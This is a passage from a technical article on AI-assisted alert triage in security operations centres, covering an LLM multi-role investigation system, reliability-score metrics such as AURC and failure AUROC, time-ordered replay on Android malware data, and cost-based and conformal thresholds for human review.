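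Empty searches are a more useful warning sign. One of the five approaches closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Attacks therefore made up 18% of those closed alerts, the same share as in the whole sample, so closing an alert after empty searches was no safer than closing one at random. A SOC can log the number of records found and have a person review closures made without any, and it doesn't need to wait for labels to do this.

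### A separate reviewer and a stricter rule for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among three language-model roles. A Strategist directs the searches and proposes a verdict. An Adversary challenges that verdict after seeing the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. A Judge makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

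On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, or 7 of 225. It passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier approaches, and cost about 11 cents per alert. The systems whose miss rates were 40.4% and 3.1% used the same model, alerts and search tools, but they differed in their instructions, number of searches, handling of results, use of separate contexts and rule for closing alerts.

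The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all on alerts that were false alarms. These reversals rescued no attacks, so the Strategist's own proposals must already have contained only the seven misses. The Judge also never asked for a second round of searching in this test, so the improvement in detection came from the first investigation. The Strategist searched more before proposing to close an alert, its instructions distinguished an empty search from evidence of harmlessness, and the rule for closing was stricter, but the study did not test any of these changes separately.

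Further runs on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, removed one role at a time.

| Roles present | Final decision by | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 50 of 54 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 51 of 54 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 52 of 54 | 4 |
| All three | Judge | 50 of 54 | 1 |

Adding a Judge with the final say reduced false alarms from nine to one (second versus fourth row). The Adversary's effect on F1 was too small to distinguish from chance (third versus fourth row). Complete AIDA caught no more attacks than the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

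The attacks in this benchmark were also unusually easy to separate from benign activity. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA's result. Choosing those rules would have required knowing the labels, but the result suggests that the benchmark does little to test whether a classifier can recognize subtle attacks. AIDA missed all three alerts from service scanning and one of the two from an attacker gaining higher privileges.

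In a second staged attack with different methods, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other after the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close the alert. Their separate contexts did not prevent the mistake because they all relied on the same incomplete evidence.

A language model can also review the written reasons for closing an alert. In an example from *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), an automated reviewer criticised a SOC report that closed an alert because the traffic served business purposes, but didn't explain which ones. Only a few SOC practitioners took part in the study's human evaluation. An automated review can find a missing justification, but confirming that the traffic was legitimate takes further records. Tsegai and colleagues propose giving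 AIDA access to maintenance records and account roles, which their experiments did not include.

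## Testing reliability scores on past data

Once the labels for a past period have arrived, a team can check whether a reliability score worked by seeing whether the wrong decisions were concentrated among those with low scores. The check requires only the old verdicts, the old scores and the labels. It is difficult to keep later information out of the check, and a classifier that has learned anything from the period it is judging will look more reliable than it was.

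### Replaying the months in order

A replay starts at a past date, such as 1 January of last year. The team trains the classifier on the labels that existed on that date, runs it on January's cases, and stores each verdict with its score. It then adds the labels that arrived during January, retrains if that was the practice at the time, and goes on to February. It waits until the end to compare the stored verdicts with all the labels it now has.

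Randomly splitting the cases from all the months into training and test data is quicker but misleading, as Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) explain in *TESSERACT*. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a classifier trained on one variant can recognise many others in the test data, including earlier ones. The researchers report that the performance of well-known Android detectors can fall by up to 50% once the test respects time order and contains a realistic share of malware. Estimates of that share for Android range from about 6% to 16%, and they used 10%.

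A test on past data can also use information from the future in less obvious ways. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited nine released programs for provenance-based intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in a graph of a computer's processes, files and network connections. Four of the programs used the test labels to choose a threshold or a version of the model. Forty trained copies of the detector Velox averaged 0.755 on a precision measure when the test labels were used to pick the best training stage for each copy, but 0.423 when the auditors used the last stage. The training data of another program, MAGIC, included events from after the test period. A SOC can make a similar mistake if it updates its database in place. If an investigation marks an address as malicious in June, a replay of March will include that mark unless someone removes it.

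A replay should include the label delay too. Successful attacks at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average to investigate, so a replay that retrains on 1 February with every January label would train the classifier on labels that were not yet available.

### The risk-coverage curve and its area

To test a reliability score on one month of decisions, an auditor sorts them from the highest score to the lowest and accepts them one at a time in that order. At each step, the coverage is the share of decisions accepted so far, and the selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the score is useful, the curve stays low and rises only towards the end, when the doubtful decisions are accepted.

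Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, describe an image classifier that was wrong on 29% of images overall but on only about 6% of the half in which it was most confident. A perfect confidence ranking would have placed every correct classification above every error, so the top 71% of images would have contained no errors.

The area under the curve (AURC) reduces it to one number. For n decisions,

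AURC = (1/n) × sum, for j from 1 to n, of (errors among the j highest-scored decisions / j)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the error rate to expect if someone picked the coverage at random. Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero when the classifier makes mistakes, so Geifman and colleagues subtract that unavoidable part:

E-AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect ordering of the same decisions

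Two other measures are common. Failure AUROC, used in the stability tests above, is the chance that a wrong decision scores lower than a right one. Error capture is the share of all errors that fall among the cases analysts have time to review, starting from the lowest score.

### Ten decisions with two errors

Suppose a classifier makes ten decisions and gets two wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. The rows of the following table differ only in the positions of the two errors. Position 1 is the decision with the highest score. Analysts can review two cases.

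| Positions of the errors | AURC | E-AURC | Failure AUROC | Errors caught in two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.031 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.5 | 0 of 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |

In the first row, the selective risk is zero for the first eight decisions, then 1/9, then 2/10. These add up to 0.311, and dividing by ten gives 0.031. In the last row, the first decision accepted is wrong, so the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, then 2/10. These add up to 3.03, which gives 0.303. A random order would average 0.2, so this order is worse than random by AURC, although its failure AUROC is exactly at chance.

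The comparison between the second and third rows also depends on the measure. They have the same failure AUROC, but the second row has a much better AURC and catches the fewest errors of the three rows. AURC differs because it counts an error at every coverage from that error's position onwards, so an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and one in last place adds 0.01.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider that weighting excessive. They propose instead averaging accepted errors as a share of all decisions, including the withheld ones. On this measure, called AUGRC, the first row scores 0.03 and the second and third both score 0.11. Switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of the six datasets they tested. The argument for AURC is that an error at the top of the ranking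 is a silent failure, which no realistic review budget would reach.

For a SOC, error capture is probably the most useful of these measures. AURC gives equal weight to accepting 5% of decisions and accepting 95%, but a SOC accepts most decisions and needs to know what its analysts will find in the rest. AURC and E-AURC are better for comparing scores for the same classifier. When classifiers differ in accuracy, E-AURC is hard to interpret, because even a random order gets about 0.18 when 20% of decisions are wrong and about 0.08 when 8% are. Failure AUROC, by contrast, does not reflect how many errors there are. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that for equally accurate classifiers, a score that is better at every point of the failure ROC curve is also better at every point of the risk-coverage curve. The second and third rows of the table can tie on one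 measure but not the other because their curves cross.

All of these measures treat a false alarm and a missed attack as equal errors. In the earlier example of a day with 100,000 events, the classifier raised 999 false alarms and missed 5 attacks. A score that put every false alarm but no missed attacks in the review queue would have an error capture of 99.5%. A SOC should therefore calculate the measures separately for alerts and for closed events.

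### AURORA: three years of Android apps

The most thorough replay of this kind in security is AURORA, from *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). The latest version, from October 2026, uses a collection of Android apps called Hypercube. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal detect it, and apps with exactly one detection are left out.

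Herzog and colleagues trained each classifier on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021, then ran it month by month on 157,012 apps from January 2022 to December 2024. After each month, they updated the classifier with labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. They used the first six months only to set the first threshold for withholding doubtful verdicts, so the results cover 30 months. They ran everything five times with different random seeds.

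They compared ten classifiers, some with more than one reliability score, which made sixteen combinations. The table shows eight of those combinations. F1 is out of 100, and the fifth column gives the change in F1 when the system withheld its doubtful verdicts, with a target of 400 withheld a month.

| Classifier and score | F1 | E-AURC | Errors caught in 400 reviews | Change in F1 on the rest | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
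|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, confidence | 43.5 | 0.054 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| RAMDA, confidence | 41.5 | 0.062 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| HCC, confidence | 39.1 | 0.054 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, neighbour score | 39.1 | 0.071 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62, 0.48 |
| DeepDrebin, confidence | 38.5 | 0.045 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility | 38.4 | 0.047 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71, 0.61 |
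| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 0.082 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56, 0.51 |
| CADE, confidence | 38.3 | 0.070 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54, 0.59 |

The 400 reviews covered 11.7% of a month's apps on average, so reviewing at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors. Every combination caught more than that, but all caught less than a third. A month with 3,400 apps and the study's typical error rate of 8.1% would have about 275 errors. Using the best score, analysts would find about 84 of them, roughly one for every five reviews, and miss the other 191.

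The first reviews were the most productive. With a review budget of 50, the best score caught 7.2% of the errors, nearly five times the share expected by chance. With a budget of 400, it caught 2.6 times the share expected by chance. The classifiers in the low-budget runs also received fewer labels for retraining, so the difference may not be due to the review budget alone. Still, one would expect this pattern if the most doubtful decisions are reviewed first.

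DRMD, a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, was the best detector, while DeepDrebin, a fairly small neural network, had the lowest E-AURC. With either classifier's scores, 400 reviews caught almost the same share of errors. Much of the difference in E-AURC came from the most confident verdicts. Among DRMD's most confident 1%, 13.0% were wrong, compared with a typical 8.1% across all verdicts. CADE's distance from known classes did worse, with 16.8% wrong in the top 1% and an above-average error rate until coverage reached about 35%. A team that used either score to choose which verdicts to automate would have started with some of the least reliable.

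These results come from Android malware and a single way of describing apps. The replay also assumes that the 400 labels arrive immediately and are correct, which a SOC cannot assume. Longer delays would probably make the classifiers worse, but their effect on the ranking is harder to predict.

### Why withholding doubtful cases lowered F1

For nine of the sixteen combinations, F1 was lower among the verdicts the system kept than among all verdicts. This can happen even when a score is good at finding errors, so the lower F1 does not by itself show that the system withheld the wrong verdicts.

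Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 60 apps, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, and misses the other 60 malicious ones. F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by that same number plus the false alarms and the misses:

F1 = 80 / (80 + 20 + 60) = 50 out of 100

Now compare two scores that each withhold 35 apps containing 15 errors.

| | Score A | Score B |
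|---|---|---|
| Correct detections withheld | 20 | 0 |
| False alarms withheld | 10 | 0 |
| Missed malware withheld | 5 | 15 |
| Correct benign verdicts withheld | 0 | 20 |
| F1 on the remaining apps | 38 | 55 |

Both scores find the same number of errors, and both reduce the error rate among the accepted apps from 8.0% to 6.7%. F1 does not count correct benign verdicts, so withholding them does not lower it, but withholding correct detections lowers it a lot. Score A lowers F1 because it withholds apps that the classifier flagged by a small margin.

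The drop does not mean that review makes the whole system worse, because the 20 detections that score A withholds go to an analyst, who may well confirm them. Herzog and colleagues point out that their figure does not measure the result after review. Score B would still be the better choice for most SOCs, because it shows analysts 15 missed attacks instead of 5.

HCC's results show how much the choice of score matters. F1 for the same verdicts fell by 13.3 points when HCC's confidence decided which to withhold, but rose by 4.1 points with a score based mainly on whether an app's nearest labelled neighbours agreed with the verdict. Yet the neighbour score caught fewer errors. It also withheld 16.2% of apps instead of 10.2%, so the comparison reflects both which apps were withheld and how many. CADE lost 35.5 points, at least partly because its confidence gave many apps identical values and,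 in about a fifth of the monthly results, fewer than 20 apps remained after withholding. The average excludes those months.

### Credibility gained F1 but aged faster

Transcendent's credibility score ranks a case against labelled cases of the predicted class. It produced the four largest gains in F1, between 6.0 and 7.0 points. On DeepDrebin, however, 400 reviews found fewer errors when cases were chosen by credibility than when they were chosen by confidence.

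This is probably because credibility can fall lower for apps classified as benign than for apps flagged as malware. In AURORA, the lower an app's malware score, the stranger it is considered as malware. Some malicious calibration apps fall on the benign side of the boundary, which makes them stranger than any app the classifier flags. If 20% of the malicious calibration apps fall there, no flagged app can have a credibility below 0.20. Far fewer benign calibration apps fall on the malicious side, so an app just inside the benign region might have a credibility of 0.02. The apps with the lowest credibility are then mostly ones the classifier called benign, as with score B above, so withholding those decisions removes few correct detections.

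Credibility also lost its ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones faster than confidence did. For DeepDrebin, the failure AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.61 with credibility and from 0.72 to 0.65 with confidence. One plausible cause is the age of the calibration apps. By December 2024, the replay had added 14,000 labelled apps to the original 67,953, so more than four-fifths of the labelled pool still dated from 2021, while DeepDrebin was being updated on its latest 5,000 training apps. The added apps were also the ones with the lowest credibility. This makes them a poor sample of ordinary new apps and breaks credibility's assumption that calibration apps and new apps are exchangeable.

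This explanation remains a conjecture, because the versions with credibility and the versions with confidence chose different apps to label, so their classifiers learned from different data. The decline was also faster with credibility for the simpler Drebin classifier, but the difference was small.

### Rankings and workload drifted

All sixteen combinations lost 0.8 to 1.6 points of F1 a month over the 30 months, despite monthly updates. In thirteen of them, the failure AUROC declined too. The failure AUROC of HCC's neighbour score ended at 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while that of HCC's confidence held steady on the same verdicts. A team tracking only HCC's accuracy could not have told which of the two scores was still working.

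The number of withheld cases also moved away from its target. At the start of each month, the replay set the threshold that would have withheld 400 apps a month over the previous six months. For thirteen combinations, the share of apps withheld was below the target on average, and for twelve of those the gap widened over time. With CADE's confidence, 23.6% of apps were withheld, about twice the target.

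Part of the problem was that the number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700. With a threshold fixed in June 2022, DeepDrebin withheld an average of only 104 apps a month, compared with 333 when the threshold was updated using the previous six months of data. The HCC neighbour score withheld more apps with the fixed threshold (1,159 a month) than with the moving one (570). Its F1 gain was 14.6 points with the fixed threshold but only 4.1 with the moving one, so most of the apparent benefit had come from withholding nearly three times as many cases as planned.

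Herzog and colleagues rank the cases within each month and then average the monthly results. If all 30 months were pooled, only 3.7% of the pairs would come from the same month, so the ranking would mostly compare apps from different months. A score would then get credit for being lower in bad months, which does not help an analyst choose among today's cases.

### Why older datasets looked easier

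Herzog and colleagues also applied the measures to three older collections of Android apps. The table shows the results for DeepDrebin with its own confidence and 400 reviews a month.

| Collection | Test period | F1 | Errors caught | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 2013–2018 | 92.8 | 70.6% | 11.8% |
| Transcendent | 2015–2018 | 89.9 | 60.5% | 15.4% |
| AndroZoo | 2020–2021 | 69.7 | 64.0% | 37.0% |
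| Hypercube | 2022–2024 | 38.5 | 30.3% | 11.7% |

On the three older collections, withholding doubtful verdicts also raised DeepDrebin's F1. The AndroZoo result is less impressive than it looks, because 400 reviews cover more than a third of that collection's apps in a month.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that detectors' performance depends partly on how researchers assemble a collection, though malware may also have become harder to detect. They tested five detectors on the APIGraph and Transcendent collections over the same years, 2014 to 2018, and all five did better on APIGraph. One way the collections differ is that APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines detect it, while Transcendent requires 4. AURORA's version of Hypercube requires 2. Malware that 15 engines recognise is probably easier for a classifier to detect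 too.

The collections also exclude borderline cases. In the dataset that Kan and colleagues used, apps with no detections are labeled benign, apps with four or more are labeled malicious, and the rest, about 9% of the source repository, are left out. They had a fair reason to exclude these apps, since ambiguous labels could put some classifiers at a disadvantage. But a reliability score is most useful on borderline apps, and a SOC cannot remove them from its queue.

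A second difference is the source of the apps. APIGraph took its benign apps from Google Play and its malware from a separate repository, VirusShare, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognising where an app came from.

The dates assigned to apps can also mislead. Collections often use the date inside an app's code file, which attackers can change and newer development tools remove by default. Chow and colleagues sampled the AndroZoo repository as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, using the same rules and range of dates. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training year, so assembling the test later made it less novel. The date VirusTotal first received an app is no better as a substitute for its release date. For malware from 2023, it matched the order of release on Google Play no more closely than random dates did.

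Finally, a single split into training and test periods can give a good result by chance, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. They found that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations. These findings don't show how much of the gap between 70.6% and 30.3% comes from easier data. The classifiers on the older collections also had different training schedules and settings, so the four rows are not a controlled comparison.

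### When the test labels are doubtful

A replay treats the late labels as the truth, so a few wrong ones can change the result a great deal. In the ten-decision example with both errors ranked last, suppose the label of the first decision is wrong. The classifier was right and very confident, but the test records an error, and AURC rises from 0.031 to 0.324. A team should therefore reinvestigate a score's confident errors before rejecting the score because of them. Some of DRMD's apparent mistakes in the top 1% could be mistakes by the antivirus engines.

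Moon and colleagues show how much the choice of labels can change a result. A detector called ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on a recording of attacks against one computer. Two published lists identify which items in that recording belonged to the attacks. ThreaTrace's own list has 12,852 entries, and the other, from a system called Orthrus, has 46. There are also two ways to score the alarms. Strict counting treats an alarm as correct only if the item that raised it is on the list. Lenient counting treats every listed item within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms within two steps of a listed item.

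| Labels | Precision, strict | Precision, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's list | 0.007 (7 of 994) | 0.938 (12,847 of 13,690) |
| Orthrus's list | 0.009 (9 of 994) | 0.037 (26 of 704) |

The 994 alarms are the same in all four cells. An analyst checking them would find seven on ThreaTrace's own list, far fewer than the 94% the lenient figure suggests. For MAGIC, changing only the labels took precision from 0.944 on ThreaTrace's list to below 0.001 on the other. Much of that gap arises because a longer list makes any alarm more likely to be correct. Moon and colleagues do not try to determine which list is right, and the numbers are not enough to determine it. A team that tests a reliability score on such data first needs to decide what it counts as an error.

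People may be unable to determine the true label from the recorded data. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of security questions to train small language models and asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI and security to answer 280 of them without seeing the labels. On 180 questions about applying a stated rule or reading a tool's output, both reviewers matched every label. The other 100 questions asked for the label that an existing dataset gave to a network record, a vehicle message or a similar observation. On these, the reviewers agreed with each other 81 times, and one matched 70 labels while the other matched 81. Both considered the evidence sufficient in only 28 cases.

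In one group of 20 network records, the reviewers gave the same answer every time, and that answer contradicted the label in six cases. These labels describe the recording session a record came from. A record from an attack session may look harmless because it is harmless, in which case the label is wrong for that record. It may also look harmless because the sign of the attack lies in some other record. The label is then right, but no classifier could infer it from the input, and a low reliability score would be the correct response. The review is small and cannot separate these two cases, but it suggests a precaution that takes little work. A team can have two analysts independently label a sample of its test cases, record whether the evidence was sufficient, and report the replay with and without the disputed cases. If the ranking of the scores changes, the labels are not good enough to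 choose between them.

### What a good replay says about next month

A replay measures how a score performed under past changes. It is evidence about next month to the extent that next month's changes are similar in kind and size, which past data cannot guarantee. The average over the whole replay is usually too optimistic a forecast, and the most recent months and the worst months are better guides. For example, DeepDrebin's F1 averaged 38.5 but fell by about 1.2 points a month, so if the decline was steady, F1 ended about 18 points below that average.

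A team can also test its forecasts by using the results so far, at each point in the replay, to predict the next month's error capture or workload, then comparing the prediction with what happened. AURORA's moving threshold is one such test for workload. Across the sixteen combinations, the median of the typical monthly deviation from the target of 400 cases was 148. A SOC with a similar record could plan for 400 reviews a month but should have some way to handle 550.

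The ranking changed more slowly. Even in the worst case, the failure AUROC fell by less than 0.006 a month on average. If the review queue selected by a score has contained more than its share of errors for many months, including recent ones, it will probably do so next month. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what analysts look at first, but a much weaker one for leaving high-scored cases unreviewed, because there were confident errors among them in the same replays and a new attack technique could add many more.

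In a SOC, the replay also counts uninvestigated attacks as correct benign verdicts, so the team needs random checks of closed events before it can draw a risk-coverage curve for them. Missed attacks are also rare, which makes capture rates imprecise. If a year's replay contains 20 missed attacks and a score would have sent 10 to review, the measured capture rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. Two scores that caught 8 and 12 of the 20 would be hard to tell apart.

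## Setting the thresholds for closing, blocking and human review

Reliability scores rank decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, but some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a wrongly closed attack costs a company $1,000 on average, and a wrongly blocked event costs $50. A classifier closes one event that has a 3% chance of being malicious and blocks another that has a 60% chance. The block is much more likely to be a mistake (40% against 3%), but the closure has the larger expected loss (0.03 × $1,000 = $30, against 0.40 × $50 = $20). An action's expected loss is called its risk, and a team that wants to minimise its losses chooses the action with the lowest risk for each event.

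### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the only choices are to close an alert or escalate it to an analyst, and p is the probability that the alert is malicious. Then

risk of closing = p × cost of a miss

risk of escalating = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Escalating has the lower risk once p is high enough. Setting the two risks equal and solving for p gives

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

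If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.0909. An alert with a 10% chance of being malicious should then go to an analyst, even though it is nine times as likely to be benign. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally harmful.

The formula assumes that p is correct for current traffic.

### A triage simulation without analysts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* tests this threshold on UNSW-NB15, one of the two collections that Alalawi used, and treats each record as an alert. No analysts took part. The three conditions, which the paper describes as interfaces that show analysts different information, were fixed rules that a program applied to the classifier's scores. The rule with a threshold of 0.7 represented analysts who rely too much on raw confidence.

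| Classifier | Escalate if | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score ≥ 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score ≥ 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score ≥ 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score ≥ 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
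| Random forest | Raw score ≥ 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score ≥ 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based rule had by far the lowest cost for both classifiers, and the paper reports the same pattern for cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But the rule changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In Alalawi's experiment, tuning the threshold alone reduced the cost as much as recalibrating did. Some of the gain also comes from escalating more alerts. The published results do not include a policy of escalating every alert, which would miss nothing and cost one unit per benign alert.

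The cost-based rule also had a safety provision that escalated any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even if it fell below the threshold. The threshold was 0.0909, so every alert in that range was already above it and the provision never had any effect. For the random forest, the supposedly harmful 0.7 rule had a slightly lower cost than the 0.5 rule.

The simulation supports the arithmetic of cost-based thresholds on traffic with many attacks, but it provides no evidence about how analysts respond to a confidence display. The paper outlines a 40-participant study as future work.

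### Adding the option of a review

A system can often block an event, close it or pay for a person to review it. Under C. K. Chow's rule, as stated in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), a classifier should hand over a case whenever the expected loss from its own verdict is at least the loss from handing over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes when both kinds of error are equally serious. If an error has a loss of 1 and a handover has a loss of c, the classifier decides alone when p, the probability that the event is malicious, is below c or above 1 − c.

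Security errors rarely cost the same, so the two thresholds need separate calculations. This example uses the costs from the start of this section. A review costs 2 and always reaches the right verdict, and correct closures and blocks cost nothing.

| Action | Risk | Cheaper than a review when |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 1,000 × p | p < 0.002 |
| Block | 50 × (1 − p) | p > 0.96 |
| Review | 2 | |

The system should close events that score below 0.002, block those above 0.96 and send the rest to an analyst. The lower threshold is so small because one missed attack costs as much as 500 reviews.

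A review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected loss of the better automatic action. Closing and blocking have the same expected loss, about 47.6, when p = 50/1,050, or about 0.048. If a review costs more than that, no event is worth reviewing, and the rule returns to a single threshold between closing and blocking.

In the earlier example of 100,000 events with 100 attacks, closing everything would cost 100,000 and reviewing everything would cost 200,000. Reviewing the classifier's 1,094 alerts and closing the rest would cost 2,188 for the reviews and 5,000 for the five missed attacks, a total of 7,188.

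### Imperfect reviewers and valuable machines

Analysts make mistakes too, which changes the thresholds more than one might expect. If s is the share of attacks that the reviewer recognises and f is the share of benign events that the reviewer wrongly blocks, then

risk of reviewing = 2 + p × (1 − s) × 1,000 + (1 − p) × f × 50

According to the operational figures in SIR-Bench, analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The table uses the upper end of each range. Its last row is for a database server, where a missed attack costs 50,000 and a wrong block costs 500.

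| Situation | Close below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0.002 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer misses 10% of attacks | 0.0022 | 0.32 |
| Reviewer also wrongly blocks 20% of benign events | 0.013 | 0.27 |
| Database server, perfect reviewer | 0.00004 | 0.996 |

If the analyst misses one attack in ten, the lower threshold barely moves but the upper one falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of being malicious. Blocking all of them stops 50 legitimate events and costs 2,500. Reviewing them costs 200, but the analyst also misses about five attacks, which cost another 5,000. Deng's cost formula for payment fraud accounts for the same effect by crediting automatic blocking with the value of the frauds that a reviewer would have missed.

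This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss any attack. An analyst is probably less likely to miss an attack when the event scores 0.9 than when it scores 0.01, so a team should measure s and f separately for different score ranges before it lowers the blocking threshold. The team could also isolate a machine temporarily and review the case afterwards, which would be a fourth action with its own cost.

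The range that needs review is much wider for the database server. The average closed event in the 100,000-event example has a probability of about 0.00005, above the server's closing threshold of 0.00004. A single threshold for the whole company would therefore be too lax for the server or too strict for ordinary laptops.

The value at stake can also vary widely in payment data. Among automatically approved card payments in one of Deng's datasets, fraud's share of the total value was 3.17 times its share of the transactions. In a set of Bitcoin transactions, the ratio was 0.043. Using the number of frauds to limit losses would therefore underestimate the loss in the card data and overestimate it in the Bitcoin data.

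### Small errors in small probabilities

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. However, an error changes the action only if it moves a probability across a threshold. With a closing threshold of 0.002 and a blocking threshold of 0.96, a case scored 0.60 instead of 0.50 still goes to human review, but one scored 0.001 instead of 0.004 is closed without review.

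Suppose 10,000 events have a stated probability of 0.001, but 40 of them are attacks. The rule closes them all, and the expected loss is 10,000. The actual loss is 40,000, twice the cost of reviewing every event. If the stated probability is instead 0.004 and only 10 events are attacks, the team spends 20,000 on reviews to avoid a loss of 10,000. Underestimating the probability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an unnecessary review wastes at most 2 per event. A team that considers 0.001 and 0.004 equally likely should use their average, 0.0025, and review the events.

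This problem would barely affect the result of the standard calibration check. A gap of 0.003 is smaller than some of the calibration errors that Alalawi's detectors had on familiar data, and those were excellent results. The team needs to check calibration among low-scoring events, which takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of these events are attacks, the team would have to label about 1,500 of them, chosen at random, and find that all are benign.

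The team must also correct the scores for the base rate before applying the threshold. If a classifier trained on balanced classes is used where the base rate is 0.1%, the threshold of 0.002 on the corrected score corresponds to a raw score of about 0.67. Applying 0.002 directly to the raw scores would send nearly everything to review.

When the probabilities are unreliable, one option is to choose the thresholds directly from labelled data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performed poorly when the probabilities contained significant errors, and that they proposed separate thresholds for each class.

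### Limiting error rates instead of costs

Many teams can't credibly estimate the cost of a missed attack, but they can say how many missed attacks they would tolerate. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026) turns such limits into thresholds. Its system closes low-scoring alerts, automatically escalates high-scoring ones as threats, and sends the rest to an analyst. The team chooses one limit for the chance of closing a threat and another for the chance of automatically escalating a benign alert.

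Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, set out the calibration steps for a rule of this kind. With a limit of 1% for both errors, they are:

1. Set aside labelled alerts that the classifier did not train on, and score them.
2. Count the threats among them, n, and calculate k = 0.01 × (n + 1), rounded down.
3. Sort the threats by score and use the k-th lowest score as the lower threshold.
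4. Do the same for the benign alerts, starting from the highest score, to get the upper threshold.
5. Close new alerts that score below both thresholds, escalate those above both, and send the rest to review.

With 999 calibration threats, k is 10. A new threat that is exchangeable with them has a 10 in 1,000 (1%) chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest of them, by the same ranking argument as for credibility. The guarantee for benign alerts works the same way. Both guarantees depend only on the order of the scores, so neither requires costs or calibrated probabilities.

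The 1% miss rate is an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Any one threshold set using 999 threats will usually have a true miss rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The dual-threshold study tested the method on an AI agent that investigated alerts in a simulated SOC. With both limits at 1%, the system automated 73.7% of decisions. It closed 1.01% of threats and automatically escalated 0.99% of benign alerts, close to what the guarantee predicts. About half of the alerts it left for analysts were threats, so the review queue contained many important cases as well as difficult ones.

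The guarantees do not specify how many alerts will need human review. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods in general and recommends estimating the review rate and the error rate among automated decisions on a separate labelled set. The dual-threshold study's second test applied four network classifiers trained on 2017 recordings to recordings from 2018. After recalibration on labelled 2018 data, the system sent 79% to 99% of alerts to review for the classifiers that had deteriorated most. The deterioration led to extra review work instead of hidden errors, but only because the team had labels from the new environment.

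### When there are too few labelled threats

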